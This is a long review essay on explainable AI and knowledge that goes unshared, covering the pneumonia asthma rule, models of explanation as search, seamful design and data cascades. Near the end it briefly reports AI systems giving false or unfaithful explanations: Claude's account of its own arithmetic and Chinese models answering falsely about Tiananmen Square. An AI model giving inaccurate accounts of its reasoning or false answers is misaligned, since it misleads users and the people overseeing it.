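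The "should know" task contributed less than the paper's title suggests. When it was added to the "really knows" task, the share of flagged photographs that were errors and the share of errors found each improved by about 5%. Together, the two tasks improved these measures by 26% and 10% over using no people. Most of the benefit therefore came from people looking at what the classifier had done. That is plausible, because people don't need to list what belongs in a conference room before they can see that a highlighted ceiling is a poor reason to call a room one. The advance list helped most when there were few annotated photographs.

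This comparison would probably have missed the asthma problem. Doctors would have listed asthma among the factors a pneumonia model should use, and the model did use it, so the two lists would have matched even though they disagreed on whether asthma raises or lowers the risk. Asking about direction too would have revealed the conflict, but somebody would still have had to explain the role of intensive care. The photographs were also an easy test of what people can state, since almost anyone, including the paid online workers who took part, can say what belongs in a kitchen.

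### What clinicians still leave unsaid

Doctors have some knowledge that no question would bring out. Zhou and colleagues give the example of treating a brain aneurysm, a bulge in a blood vessel, by threading a catheter to it and filling it with fine coils. Specialists judge which coil to use and where to place the catheter partly from experience that they can't fully put into words. They pass this knowledge on mainly through demonstration, mentoring and discussion of cases, much as the grandmasters learned from examples. However, the paper proposes a theory and illustrates it with the career of one acupuncturist, so we can't learn from it how much of a typical doctor's knowledge is of this kind.

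Few studies of doctors and AI have focused on what doctors know that a model does not. *Investigating Context in How Clinicians Make Sense of AI* (Mingels, Piehl and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed interviews from 2024 with eight clinicians and eight AI experts in the Netherlands. The clinicians wanted to know how to act on a system's output in their own work, whereas the AI experts were more concerned with technical characteristics and performance measures. The clinicians also described learning what a system was good for by experimenting with it. This practical knowledge would be useful to developers, but the clinicians may never write it down.

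The interview guide suggests why such knowledge stays with clinicians. The interviewer asked them what information they received about AI systems and what they would like to receive. No topic covered what they knew about their patients or their hospital that developers might have missed. Mingels and colleagues criticise the original study's assumption that clinicians lack information and would use AI more safely if they were given more. That assumption also makes it easy to overlook information that clinicians could give.

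The older literature is larger but has a related gap. *Stakeholder perspectives towards diagnostic artificial intelligence* (Kuo, Freethy and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 44 studies in which 689 people gave interviews and 402 joined focus groups. None of these studies was designed to measure what doctors leave unsaid, so they offer only indirect evidence about it. Many of them also asked about hypothetical systems. A doctor thinking about AI in general can say whether she would trust it, but she has no particular prediction to object to, like the one that brought out the missing fact in the pneumonia project.

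### Experts who are wrong or too busy

Doctors' stated knowledge doesn't always improve a model. Experts had divided age and other measurements into ranges. When Caruana and colleagues trained the additive model on those ranges instead of the exact values, its accuracy fell by about 0.01, which was most of its advantage over logistic regression. The curves the model had learned from the exact values contained useful detail that the ranges left out.

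Experts can also invent a reason for a pattern that has none. In the pneumonia model, the risk of death rises slightly at age 67 and again at 86. Caruana and colleagues suggest that retirement at around 65 may have changed people's activity, insurance or willingness to see a doctor, and that doctors may treat patients over 85 differently. They add that the second rise could be an accident of the data, and propose training the model on other samples to see whether it persists. A doctor who saw only the graph might accept the first plausible explanation that came to mind, and so keep a faulty term in the model or delete a sound one.

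The explanation for the asthma pattern deserves the same caution, because Caruana and colleagues state it as fact but give no figures for how many asthma patients went to intensive care or how they fared there. Asthma patients might also have died less often because they noticed breathing problems early and came to hospital sooner. Caruana and colleagues suspect something similar about chronic lung disease. The rule is unsafe for deciding whom to send home under either explanation, but the two could call for different corrections.

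Some experts don't treat a surprising output as a reason to think again. One study in Kuo and colleagues' review observed 14 radiologists in a German hospital who used an AI system to diagnose strokes. Some examined the system's results whether or not the results matched their own view. Others relied on it more when it confirmed what they had concluded, and others found no benefit in it. Only the habit of examining results either way is likely to bring out knowledge that contradicts the model.

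Caruana (2017) argued in a talk that an expert must be able to understand and edit a medical model before anyone uses it on patients. An expert could do this in an afternoon for a model with 56 terms. The readmission model had 4,456, and a doctor who spent one minute on each would need 74 hours. Caruana and colleagues suggest sorting the terms by importance, or showing only those that matter for a given patient, usually fewer than 100. Each patient's list runs from the terms that raise the risk most to those that lower it most. A term like the one for asthma would be at the bottom, so a doctor who checked only the top few terms to see why a patient was in danger would miss it.

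## When both sides hold the needed knowledge but do not find it in time

*Why Trust in AI May Be Inevitable* (Truong, Puranam and Tsetlin, 2025) uses a mathematical model to argue that an explanation can fail even if both parties are honest, want it to succeed and already share the knowledge it needs. They may not find that knowledge before it makes sense to end the conversation.

### Explanation as a search

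The model has an explainer and a listener. Each has a network of concepts, with links between concepts that fit together. To convey a target concept that the listener lacks, the explainer has to find a concept they both have and show how it leads to the target. For example, an engineer could explain a random forest to a doctor by starting from second opinions, because the forest also combines many separate judgements.

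At each step, the explainer tries one concept and finds out whether the listener has it. Truong and colleagues make assumptions that favour success:

- Both parties gain the same benefit B if the explanation succeeds and bear the same cost for each step, so neither has a reason to hold back.
- The explainer can express every concept, and the listener understands what the explainer says.
- The listener accepts any chain of links, however long.
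- Every concept in the explainer's network links directly to every other, so the explainer can try them in any order.

What the parties don't know is which concepts they share, or how many. If the explainer has N_R concepts, including the target, and shares N_K of them with the listener, a random search takes on average

N_R / (N_K + 1)

steps. With 300 concepts, that is 150 steps if they share one, 27 if they share ten and about six if they share 50. Truong and colleagues infer that explanation becomes much easier above a critical mass of shared knowledge, but the formula has no such threshold. The largest saving comes from the second shared concept, which cuts the average from 150 steps to 100.

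The explainer gives up when the next step costs more than it is likely to bring in. At step t, the expected benefit is

B · μ_t / (N_R − t),

where μ_t is the number of shared concepts that the explainer still expects to find among the N_R − t untried ones. Each failure suggests that the two have less in common. If the explainer begins by considering every possible number of shared concepts equally likely, the chance of success is 1/2 at the first step, 1/3 at the second, 1/4 at the third and so on. (The paper gives a slightly different value for the second step because of a slip in the algebra, which doesn't affect the argument.)

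A rational explainer may therefore stop before trying every shared concept. The paper's main result is that shared knowledge is necessary but not sufficient for an explanation.

An explainer who is confident of some overlap will keep trying for longer, because a failure then mainly rules out one concept and makes the others more promising. The stopping rule can then be wrong, because it considers only the next step. Suppose the explainer knows that the listener has exactly one of ten concepts, and each step subtracts B/8 from the benefit B. The first step has only a one in ten chance of success, so an explainer following the rule would not start. But a full search would take 5.5 steps on average and subtract about 0.69B, leaving a net benefit of about 0.31B. The main result still holds, because the rule is sound when the chances only fall.

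### A refused loan

Truong and colleagues mention an expert who explains a refused loan by talking about feature importance and gradient descent, which mean nothing to most applicants. The small network below is invented to show how much the starting point matters. A loan officer wants to explain why an applicant's risk score was too high, and has six other concepts to draw on:

- The risk score links to feature importance (how much each input matters to the model) and to the debt-to-income ratio.
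- Feature importance links to boosted trees (the type of model) and to log-odds (the scale of the score). Boosted trees link to gradient descent (the way the model learned).
- The debt-to-income ratio links to the money left after monthly bills.

The applicant knows only the last of these. The officer can move only along the links and goes back when he reaches a dead end.

| Step | Officer starts with the model | Officer starts with the applicant's finances |
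|---|---|---|
| 1 | Feature importance | Debt-to-income ratio |
| 2 | Boosted trees | Money left after bills (shared) |
| 3 | Gradient descent | |
| 4 | Log-odds | |
| 5 | Debt-to-income ratio | |
| 6 | Money left after bills (shared) | |

One search takes six steps and the other takes two, although the officer and the applicant each know the same things in both. If the officer tried the concepts in random order, the search would take 7/2 = 3.5 steps on average.

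Suppose that each step takes two minutes and a successful explanation is worth nine minutes of their time. If the officer has no idea how many of the six concepts the applicant knows, the first four steps have expected benefits of 4.5, 3, 2.25 and 1.8 minutes. He stops after the third, having reached gradient descent. He knows that her bills counted against her, and she knows how little money they leave her, but neither has mentioned it.

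### Guessing what the listener lacks

The officer could choose a better starting point if he had some idea of what the applicant knows. The agent in the birthday cake example from *Finding Uncommon Ground* is a household robot, which forms such an idea from its earlier dealings with the user. The cake is large and has a lot of icing, and the robot has put it on the patio. Its reasoning has four parts:

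1. The cake is for later, so it has to stay cool.
2. Food that has to stay cool normally goes in the fridge.
3. This cake is too big for the fridge, and the rule about size overrides the usual one.
4. It is cool on the patio.

The user asks why the cake is outside. She had expected to find it in the hallway, which she thinks is just as cool, but she doesn't say so. The robot could give its last step of reasoning, that the cake needed a cool place and the fridge was not an option, or its most specific rule, that cakes of this size don't fit in the fridge. Neither explanation would help, because she already knows these things.

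The robot therefore ranks its facts and rules by how much evidence it has that she shares them. Something she told the robot gets three stars, something it knows she has noticed gets two, and something she has accepted before gets one. She said the cake was for later. She has been in the kitchen, so she knows how warm it is there. She didn't object when the robot once found another place for food that was too big for the fridge. The robot has no evidence that she knows the temperature on the patio, so it mentions that. A user who had been outside but misjudged the size of the fridge would need a different answer.

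An explanation usually needs both the kind of knowledge the robot looks for, which the user lacks, and the kind the loan officer looks for, which the applicant already has. A new fact is little use to someone who can't connect it to anything they know.

The paper proposes this method but reports no working robot or test with users. The stars in its example were chosen to show how the idea would work. A user who doesn't object may not have noticed where the robot put the food. The paper acknowledges that several facts may have no support and that a user may change her mind. The method also needs explicit rules, which a neural network lacks, and a returning user, whereas a first-time loan applicant has no history with the bank. The paper adds that explanations for medical and legal decisions may have to be complete or the same for everyone, so tailoring them could be wrong.

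### What listeners add for themselves

Even when an explanation mentions the right fact, the listener may not take it as intended. *GFGE* (2026) notes that people interpret an explanation through their own framework, which may differ from the one behind it. They may also think they have learned more than the explanation contains. Psychologists call a related tendency the illusion of explanatory depth, in which people believe they understand things, such as compound interest, far more deeply than they do.

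Xuan, Small and colleagues (2023), in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, tested whether people notice what an explanation leaves out. They showed 200 people in the UK explanations of a model that predicted whether someone was at high risk of a chronic disease. The data contained seven measurements, such as glucose and body mass index (BMI). For 101 participants the model was a logistic regression that used all seven, and for the other 99 it was a decision tree that used only three. Both models are simple enough to explain with complete accuracy, so the researchers could rule out unfaithful explanations as the cause of any mistake.

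Each participant saw four kinds of explanation:

- the model itself, as an equation or a tree;
- a bar chart of how important each measurement is overall;
- a plot of how the prediction for one person changes as two measurements vary;
- a counterfactual, which gives the smallest change that would lead to a better prediction for one person.

For each explanation, participants judged two statements as true, false or impossible to infer. The explanation settled one statement and left the other open. One open statement about the bar chart was that a higher BMI and insulin level would raise the predicted risk. The chart can't settle this, because it shows how much a measurement matters but not whether it raises or lowers the risk. Leaving out the direction would also have hidden the pneumonia model's mistake about asthma.

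Participants understood the bar chart and the plot best, but were also more likely to read things into these two that weren't there. Those who made this mistake were more confident than those who recognised that the explanation left the question open. A developer who only asked users whether they had understood would therefore miss the problem.

The comparison between the four kinds is less certain, because each kind had its own statements and some may have been harder than others. Participants may also have assumed that a survey question must have an answer, though a patient or a loan applicant may well assume the same of an explanation.

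### Explanations in pairs

Few people would finish reading a warning that listed everything an explanation leaves out. Users who are free to explore a model may still not find what they need. *Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations to Mitigate Misunderstanding in XAI* (Xuan, Sokol and colleagues, 2025) proposes adding a second explanation that corrects the mistake people are likely to make with the first.

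In one example, a model predicts someone's risk of a heart attack, and a chart shows that cholesterol contributed most to the prediction. The person may conclude that lowering cholesterol alone would be enough. A counterfactual shows that smaller changes in both blood pressure and exercise would alter the prediction. Without the chart, the person might think those two factors matter most, when cholesterol contributed more.

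The second explanation should add new information and repeat little, but share enough context for people to connect the two. It may also give a broader or more detailed view. The paper measures what it adds as

gain = H(Y) − I(X; Y),

where H(Y) is the amount of intelligible information in the second explanation and I(X; Y) is the amount it shares with the first. If a counterfactual makes five points and the chart already makes two of them, the gain is three. But the paper doesn't settle how to count such points. For a given second explanation, the gain is also highest when the two have nothing in common, which the paper considers too disjointed. The right amount of overlap remains a matter of judgement.

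Xuan and colleagues leave user tests to future work. They give a counterfactual paired with a chart of overall importance as an example of a bad match, but Bove, Laugel and colleagues (2024), in *Why do explanations fail?*, cite an earlier experiment, from 2022, in which that combination helped people understand. Both explanations in the heart attack pair concern the model's prediction, and neither shows whether the person would really be less likely to have a heart attack.

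### Whether trust has to take over

Truong and colleagues conclude that people may always have to trust some AI systems without understanding them. They consider this second best, because someone who accepts a conclusion on trust can't easily adapt it or explain it to others. They also warn that language models may win trust with fluent but false explanations. They recommend that AI systems earn trust through a record of reliable results in a particular field, as calculators have.

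Their model supports the weaker conclusion that an attempt at explanation can end too early, even when the explanation is possible. If the loan officer stopped because the appointment was over, he could begin the next one with log-odds and reach the applicant's bills in three steps. Truong and colleagues acknowledge that their networks never change, whereas in reality each successful explanation adds links that later ones can use. *Using Learning Theories to Evolve Human-Centered XAI* (2026) similarly suggests treating explanations as a way of learning and questions whether they should aim to be complete.

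If the officer stopped because another step no longer seemed worthwhile, a second appointment alone wouldn't help, but the applicant could point him towards her finances by asking, "Is it because of my car loan?" The listener in the model can't ask such questions, because she can only recognise a concept or fail to. A conversation like the one Kim and colleagues imagine between a chess program and its student would allow them. But *Contextualized Dynamic Explanations* (2026) points out that interactive explanations don't fully make up for missing background knowledge.

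A listener can also check an explanation by testing what follows from it. If the officer says that paying off the car loan would bring the score below the limit, the bank can run the application again without that debt. The owner of the cake can step outside and feel how cool it is. Such a test supports only the claim it tests. Some tests are also too dangerous to run, such as sending a pneumonia patient home to see what happens. The applicant doesn't have to take the officer's explanation on trust, though she still has to rely on the bank to rerun the application honestly.

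Truong and colleagues also argue that an AI system's decisions become harder to explain as it learns more. This holds if the number of concepts it shares with the listener stays the same, but a language model that learns from more human writing probably also shares more concepts with its users. Going from 300 concepts with ten shared to 600 with 20 shared raises the average search only from 27 steps to 29.

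Truong and colleagues are too optimistic about AI when they say that machines have no incentive to withhold information and can put tacit knowledge into words. Claude's account of how it added 36 and 59 suggests otherwise, as do the Chinese models that give false answers about Tiananmen Square. An AI system's explanation can therefore fail even if the system finds the right starting point at once.

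### From computing explanations to communication

Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) go further in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, a position paper with about 50 authors, and call for the field to change direction. They argue that the field wrongly treats knowledge as something to compute, although people learn mostly by reading and by communicating with teachers and colleagues, and scientists check one another's claims. They mainly object to explaining a complex model to its users with a simpler stand-in. They still support models that people can read directly and tools that help developers study a network.

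They argue that if people can understand the stand-in model and it matches the original model completely, the original was never really opaque. If it doesn't match, somebody has to explain the difference, which requires a third model, then a fourth and so on. They also cite a study of 457 clinicians in which a biased AI system with explanations lowered diagnostic accuracy by 9.1 percentage points, and the explanations didn't help the clinicians notice the bias.

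They propose that experts test and certify what AI systems produce, and that everyone else rely on those experts. People already take acetaminophen (paracetamol) safely, although nobody fully understands how it works. They therefore mainly envisage communication among experts, and between experts and AI systems. *Explanations as Dialogues* (2026) focuses more on users. It argues that the explanation should itself be a dialogue, and criticises work that uses conversation only to deliver a finished explanation.

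The dilemma isn't convincing. An incomplete stand-in can be useful if developers measure how often it agrees with the original, and they don't need a third model for that. The applicant learns from certification that the model is generally reliable, but not why it refused her or what she could change. A dangerous model can also pass a check against outcomes alone. Hospital records, for example, would have supported the asthma rule.

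Communication doesn't remove the need for computation either. Before the officer can discuss the applicant's debts, somebody has to work out that they affected the score. *Who Are You Explaining To?* (2026) separates the evidence for an explanation from the way it reaches an audience, and notes that correct evidence that doesn't suit its audience can still lead people to rely on a system inappropriately.

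Bove and colleagues would improve methods that explain a model after training rather than abandon them. They attribute many failures to a poor fit between the model, the method of explanation and the user, and recommend considering the three together during design. They also recommend stating the methods' limits openly and letting users ask questions.

Afroogh and colleagues reply to such reformers that an expert who approves an unfaithful explanation only makes a falsehood more credible. That is a good reason to test whether an explanation is faithful before showing it to anyone, as Bove and colleagues also recommend. But an expert could also reject an unfaithful explanation. Afroogh and colleagues acknowledge weaknesses in their own plan. Experts have biases and may take a long time to certify a system, powerful interests could capture the process, and people without access to certified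 experts could be left behind.

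## Data problems that practitioners know about and do not pass on

Experts who certify an AI system can test its outputs, but they rely on other people for much of what they know about its data. Those people may know of faults they have never written down or mentioned.

Sambasivan, Kapania and colleagues (2021), in *Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work*, interviewed 53 people building AI for high-stakes uses such as cancer diagnosis, lending and wildlife protection. Of these, 23 worked in India or on projects there, 16 in the United States and 14 in East and West Africa. The researchers, all at Google, describe "data cascades", in which a fault in the data leads to further problems and does harm later, often once the system is in use. Of the interviewees, 92% reported at least one cascade and 45% reported two or more.

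| Cause | Interviewees who reported it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Changes in the physical world | 54.7% | Weather moves a roadside camera, and the model stops detecting traffic violations |
| Too little expertise in the field | 43.4% | Most poaching attacks are missing from the data of an anti-poaching model |
| Conflicting rewards | 32.1% | Data collectors leave a GPS app recording once an hour instead of every five minutes |
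| Poor documentation | 20.8% | A medical robotics team loses four months of data |

The researchers found many interviewees through professional networks and personal contacts, so the 92% is not an estimate for AI projects in general. Not every cascade involves an unknown known. When wind moves a camera, for example, probably nobody knows until the system fails.

### Two faults that somebody could have reported

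The anti-poaching model, built in India, predicted where poachers were likely to strike. Patrollers who saw the predictions said the locations were wrong. The developers then worked with them more closely and learned that the data left out most of the attacks. The model was already deployed by then, and the patrollers had few resources. If they had followed its predictions, they might have patrolled some areas too heavily and left poachers free to move elsewhere. The patrollers knew about the attacks and the developers knew what was in the dataset, but probably neither group knew about the gap until they talked.

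The US robotics team's collaborators changed the dataset's schema, the layout that determines what each part means, without understanding the context. The data also lacked metadata, the information about how, when and where they were collected. Whoever changed the schema could have told the team in a sentence, but may not have realised that the information was useful. Other interviewees described field workers who made up data. That is closer to Žižek's sense of an unknown known, because the workers knew what they had done and had a reason not to say so.

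### Why nobody passed it on

Interviewees needed to know what equipment had produced the data, where, when and in what weather, but often no one had recorded this, so they had to guess or throw data away. One developer made assumptions about the timestamps on power plant data, which turned out not to match the satellite data. An aquaculture team, by contrast, wrote a plan in advance and took detailed field notes because it had a rare chance to collect data in a Nordic ocean. When the team later traced a fault in the data, it saved a large part of the dataset because someone had noted the time of a lunch break.

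Data work also brought little reward. A new model can earn its developer citations and job offers, while employers can't easily track improvements to a dataset. Data collectors may gain even less. A community health worker in India pointed out that the salary was 3,000 rupees a month whether or not the work was good. But high payments sometimes led people to collect too much data of one kind.

Developers also did not always pass on what they knew. In one Indian healthcare project, 25% to 30% of doctors' recordings lasted less than ten minutes, which made them useless for the analysis. The developers knew that length mattered, but the recordings became more likely to be usable only after they explained this to the doctors. In another project, field partners could see live indicators of data quality, and the developer reported that quality improved.

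Finally, many teams assumed their data were reliable and consulted subject experts only when a model performed badly. The pneumonia project did involve doctors from early on, but apparently nobody asked them which patients went to intensive care.

These interviews took place between May and July 2020, so the percentages describe practice at that time. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), at Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, describe a newer form of the problem in *Constraint-Driven Context Engineering*. They report that organisations now often come to them with an AI system that works but is too generic. The system lacks the field's rules and habits, some of which exist only in people's judgement, such as a teacher's sense of what shows that a pupil has understood an idea. In one project, auditors working with the model's output found inconsistencies in their office's written criteria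 and refined the criteria. The asthma rule similarly prompted doctors to mention intensive care. Xu and colleagues studied only three projects and did not count data faults, so their work can't show whether cascades have become rarer.

### What organisations keep out

Missing records and late consultation can keep people uninformed even when everyone would welcome the information. Rayner (2012), in *Uncomfortable knowledge*, is concerned with information that an organisation would rather not have. He starts from the observation that people and institutions can't act on the world in all its complexity. They need a simplified version that doesn't contradict itself, so they have to leave out much of what is known, especially anything that conflicts with that version. He calls the conflicting part uncomfortable knowledge, and names four strategies for keeping it out:

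- **Denial:** the organisation refuses to acknowledge the information, even when outsiders bring it up.
- **Dismissal:** it accepts that the information exists but rejects it as wrong or irrelevant.
- **Diversion:** it starts some other activity that draws attention away from the issue.
- **Displacement:** it manages a stand-in for the problem, such as a computer model, instead of the problem itself.

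Displacement fits the interviews best. Practitioners mostly judged their data by the accuracy of the resulting model. But accuracy on test data from the same source shows only how well the model fits those data. A model could predict every recorded poaching attack and still be useless if most attacks were never recorded. A team that worked only on raising its accuracy would be managing the dataset instead of the poaching. However, Sambasivan and colleagues point out that there was no standard measure of data quality, which may be why many teams relied on accuracy.

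The evidence for diversion is weaker. Some practitioners tuned their models to score well in demonstrations, because clients expected "magic" and showed little interest in the underlying data. A good demonstration can distract a client from the data, but the interviews don't show that anyone intended this or was hiding a particular fault.

The paper's closest example of dismissal is a general disdain for experts outside machine learning. It quotes an old joke, attributed to the speech researcher Frederick Jelinek, that his system improved whenever he fired a linguist. The joke shows an attitude, but not somebody rejecting a specific warning. The patrollers' complaint is a counterexample, because the developers followed it up. *Juggling Ambiguity in Sustained Ignoring Work* (Essén and Alvesson, 2026) describes a clearer example from outside AI, a university hospital where people dismissed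 repeated warnings over a long period. To keep doing this, they had to go on justifying it to themselves and to others, and they combined seeking knowledge with avoiding it.

None of the data cascades is a clear case of denial. An interview study is unlikely to find one, since people who refuse to acknowledge a problem won't describe it to a researcher. The Chinese developers whose models give false answers about Tiananmen Square come closer to denial. But they withhold the information from users, and Rayner is mainly interested in what an institution excludes from its own view of the world.

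### Writing it down

The obvious remedy for missing records is to require people to keep them. In 2018, Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed datasheets for datasets, in which the makers of a dataset answer a standard set of questions, including how they collected the data and what is missing. Model cards are similar documents for trained models, and cover what a model is for and how well it works for different groups of people.

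A standard question can prompt people to share facts they wouldn't have thought worth mentioning. If the developers had been asked which poaching attacks their dataset might miss, they might have gone to the patrollers sooner. A required log of changes could have warned the robotics team about the new schema. But someone who has made up data is unlikely to admit it on a form.

The evidence that documentation works is indirect. Sambasivan and colleagues found that the teams with the fewest cascades kept clear records. Those teams also ran their models often, worked closely with experts in the field and monitored incoming data, so we can't tell how much the records contributed. A better test would be to give several teams the same faulty dataset, give only some of them a datasheet, and count how many in each group find the fault before releasing a model.

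Documentation of a data problem also has to reach the people who use the data. A note in an earlier paper had explained why so many heart rates in the pneumonia data were zero, but Caruana and colleagues worked out the reason for themselves.

### Deciding what users should see

Datasheets are mostly for other developers. *Seamful XAI* (Ehsan, Liao and colleagues, 2022) focuses on the people who use a system. It defines a "seam" as a mismatch between what designers assumed and the conditions in which people use the system. The concept comes from earlier work on computing in everyday settings. *Explainable AI Reloaded* (Ehsan and Riedl, 2024) illustrates the idea with a home WiFi map that shows the dead zones so that people can avoid them.

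In the main example in *Seamful XAI*, an AI system rejects a loan application from Ahmed, one of the bank's best customers. Nadia, the loan officer, reads an explanation that lists the features behind the decision and sees nothing wrong. But the system dates from 2020, when a customer could have at most three active loans. A rule change in 2021 raised the limit to five, and Ahmed has four. Even a perfectly faithful account of the model's calculation might not tell Nadia that the rule is out of date. Somebody at the bank presumably knows about the new limit, and somebody knows when the system last changed. If either told Nadia about the mismatch, she could ask for a manual review.

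Ehsan and colleagues propose a process for finding such mismatches:

1. The team imagines what could go wrong, such as officers relying on the system too much.
2. It asks what it could do to *make* that happen, and looks for answers at each stage from data collection to later updates. It writes down each seam as a difference between what the designers expected and what may happen in practice.
3. It decides which seams to show. A seam qualifies if it helps users act on the system's advice, gives them grounds to reject it, or helps them adapt it to their own purposes. The team may hide the others.

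The researchers tried the process with 43 people, including data scientists, designers, product managers, researchers and five loan officers. Each worked through the loan scenario in a session averaging 65 minutes. Only one knew anything about seamful design beforehand, but everyone described at least one seam. Together they produced 85 seams and chose to show 47, of which 35 concerned what happens after a system is in use.

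Participants could also apply the idea to their own work. One recalled an algorithm for allocating international aid. Its developers had removed race from the data and assumed this would make it fair, but it discriminated by ZIP code instead. Another mentioned airline prices set by a model from before the Covid-19 pandemic, and thought travel agents who knew this would neither trust the model blindly nor reject it altogether.

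These results suggest that people can learn the process quickly, but they don't show that it improves decisions. No loan officer used the resulting information on real applications, and there was no comparison group. Participants also had help from a facilitator, who gave them sample problems and sample seams. Ehsan and colleagues call their findings formative, not evaluative. Researchers could next give loan officers a mix of sound and faulty recommendations, show the seams to half of the officers, and measure whether that half caught more of the faulty recommendations without rejecting more of the sound ones.

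Some of the necessary knowledge may come from other users rather than developers. Ehsan and Riedl describe a salesman, Aziz, who offers a client the price an AI tool suggests and loses the sale. He didn't know that more than 65% of his colleagues had rejected the tool's price, or that a director had sold the product at a loss because of pandemic budget cuts. They suggest showing such decisions next to the tool's advice, along with who made them, when and why. In a study they cite of people who use AI in sales, cybersecurity and healthcare, this information helped participants judge how far to trust the system.

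### When leaving something out is reasonable

The most familiar drawback of telling users about every fault is information overload. *Explainability Pitfalls* (2021) recommends that seamful explanations reveal what helps people understand a system and conceal what distracts them. *Sensible AI* (2022) suggests prompting a doctor to look at cases similar to her patient's that received a different diagnosis, but warns against giving users too much information. *PatchLens* (2026), drawing on earlier work on seamful design, notes that no system reveals everything, so designers always have to choose what to show.

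Disclosure could also create legal risks or help people misuse a system. If the bank tells Nadia that its system applies an outdated rule, a rejected applicant's lawyer might use that warning against the bank. A public list of the places missing from the anti-poaching data could help poachers. Both risks are plausible, but the seamful study did not measure either.

Every explanation leaves something out, so an omission alone doesn't show that an organisation is avoiding the truth. It matters more whether the missing fact would change what the user does. Nadia would probably treat Ahmed's application differently if she knew about the outdated limit, so the bank can't reasonably leave it out as clutter. If a fact is useful but dangerous, the organisation can restrict who receives it, for example by telling patrollers, but not the public, about the gaps in the data. Fear of liability is a weaker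 reason for silence, because silence protects the organisation but harms the user, and the fear is likely to be greatest when the fault is serious.

The timing of an organisation's choice of criteria also matters. Participants in the seamful study worried that a product team eager to launch might clash with an ethics team over what to show, and suggested that teams agree on their goals before they start. It is harder for a team to tailor a rule to an embarrassing fault if it adopts the rule before it knows which faults will turn up. One weakness of the process is that it lets teams rank seams by how well they fit business goals when too many qualify. It also has teams give a reason for each seam they show, but not for each one they hide. Participants left out 38 of their 85 seams. Written reasons for leaving them out would let somebody outside the team check whether they were irrelevant or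 merely inconvenient.

Investigating alone doesn't prove an organisation's good faith, since the people at the hospital sought knowledge while ignoring warnings. Rayner suggests that institutions may need "clumsy" arrangements that keep uncomfortable knowledge in the discussion even though it complicates matters. In the anti-poaching project, such an arrangement might let patrollers stop the use of a model until its developers answered their objections.
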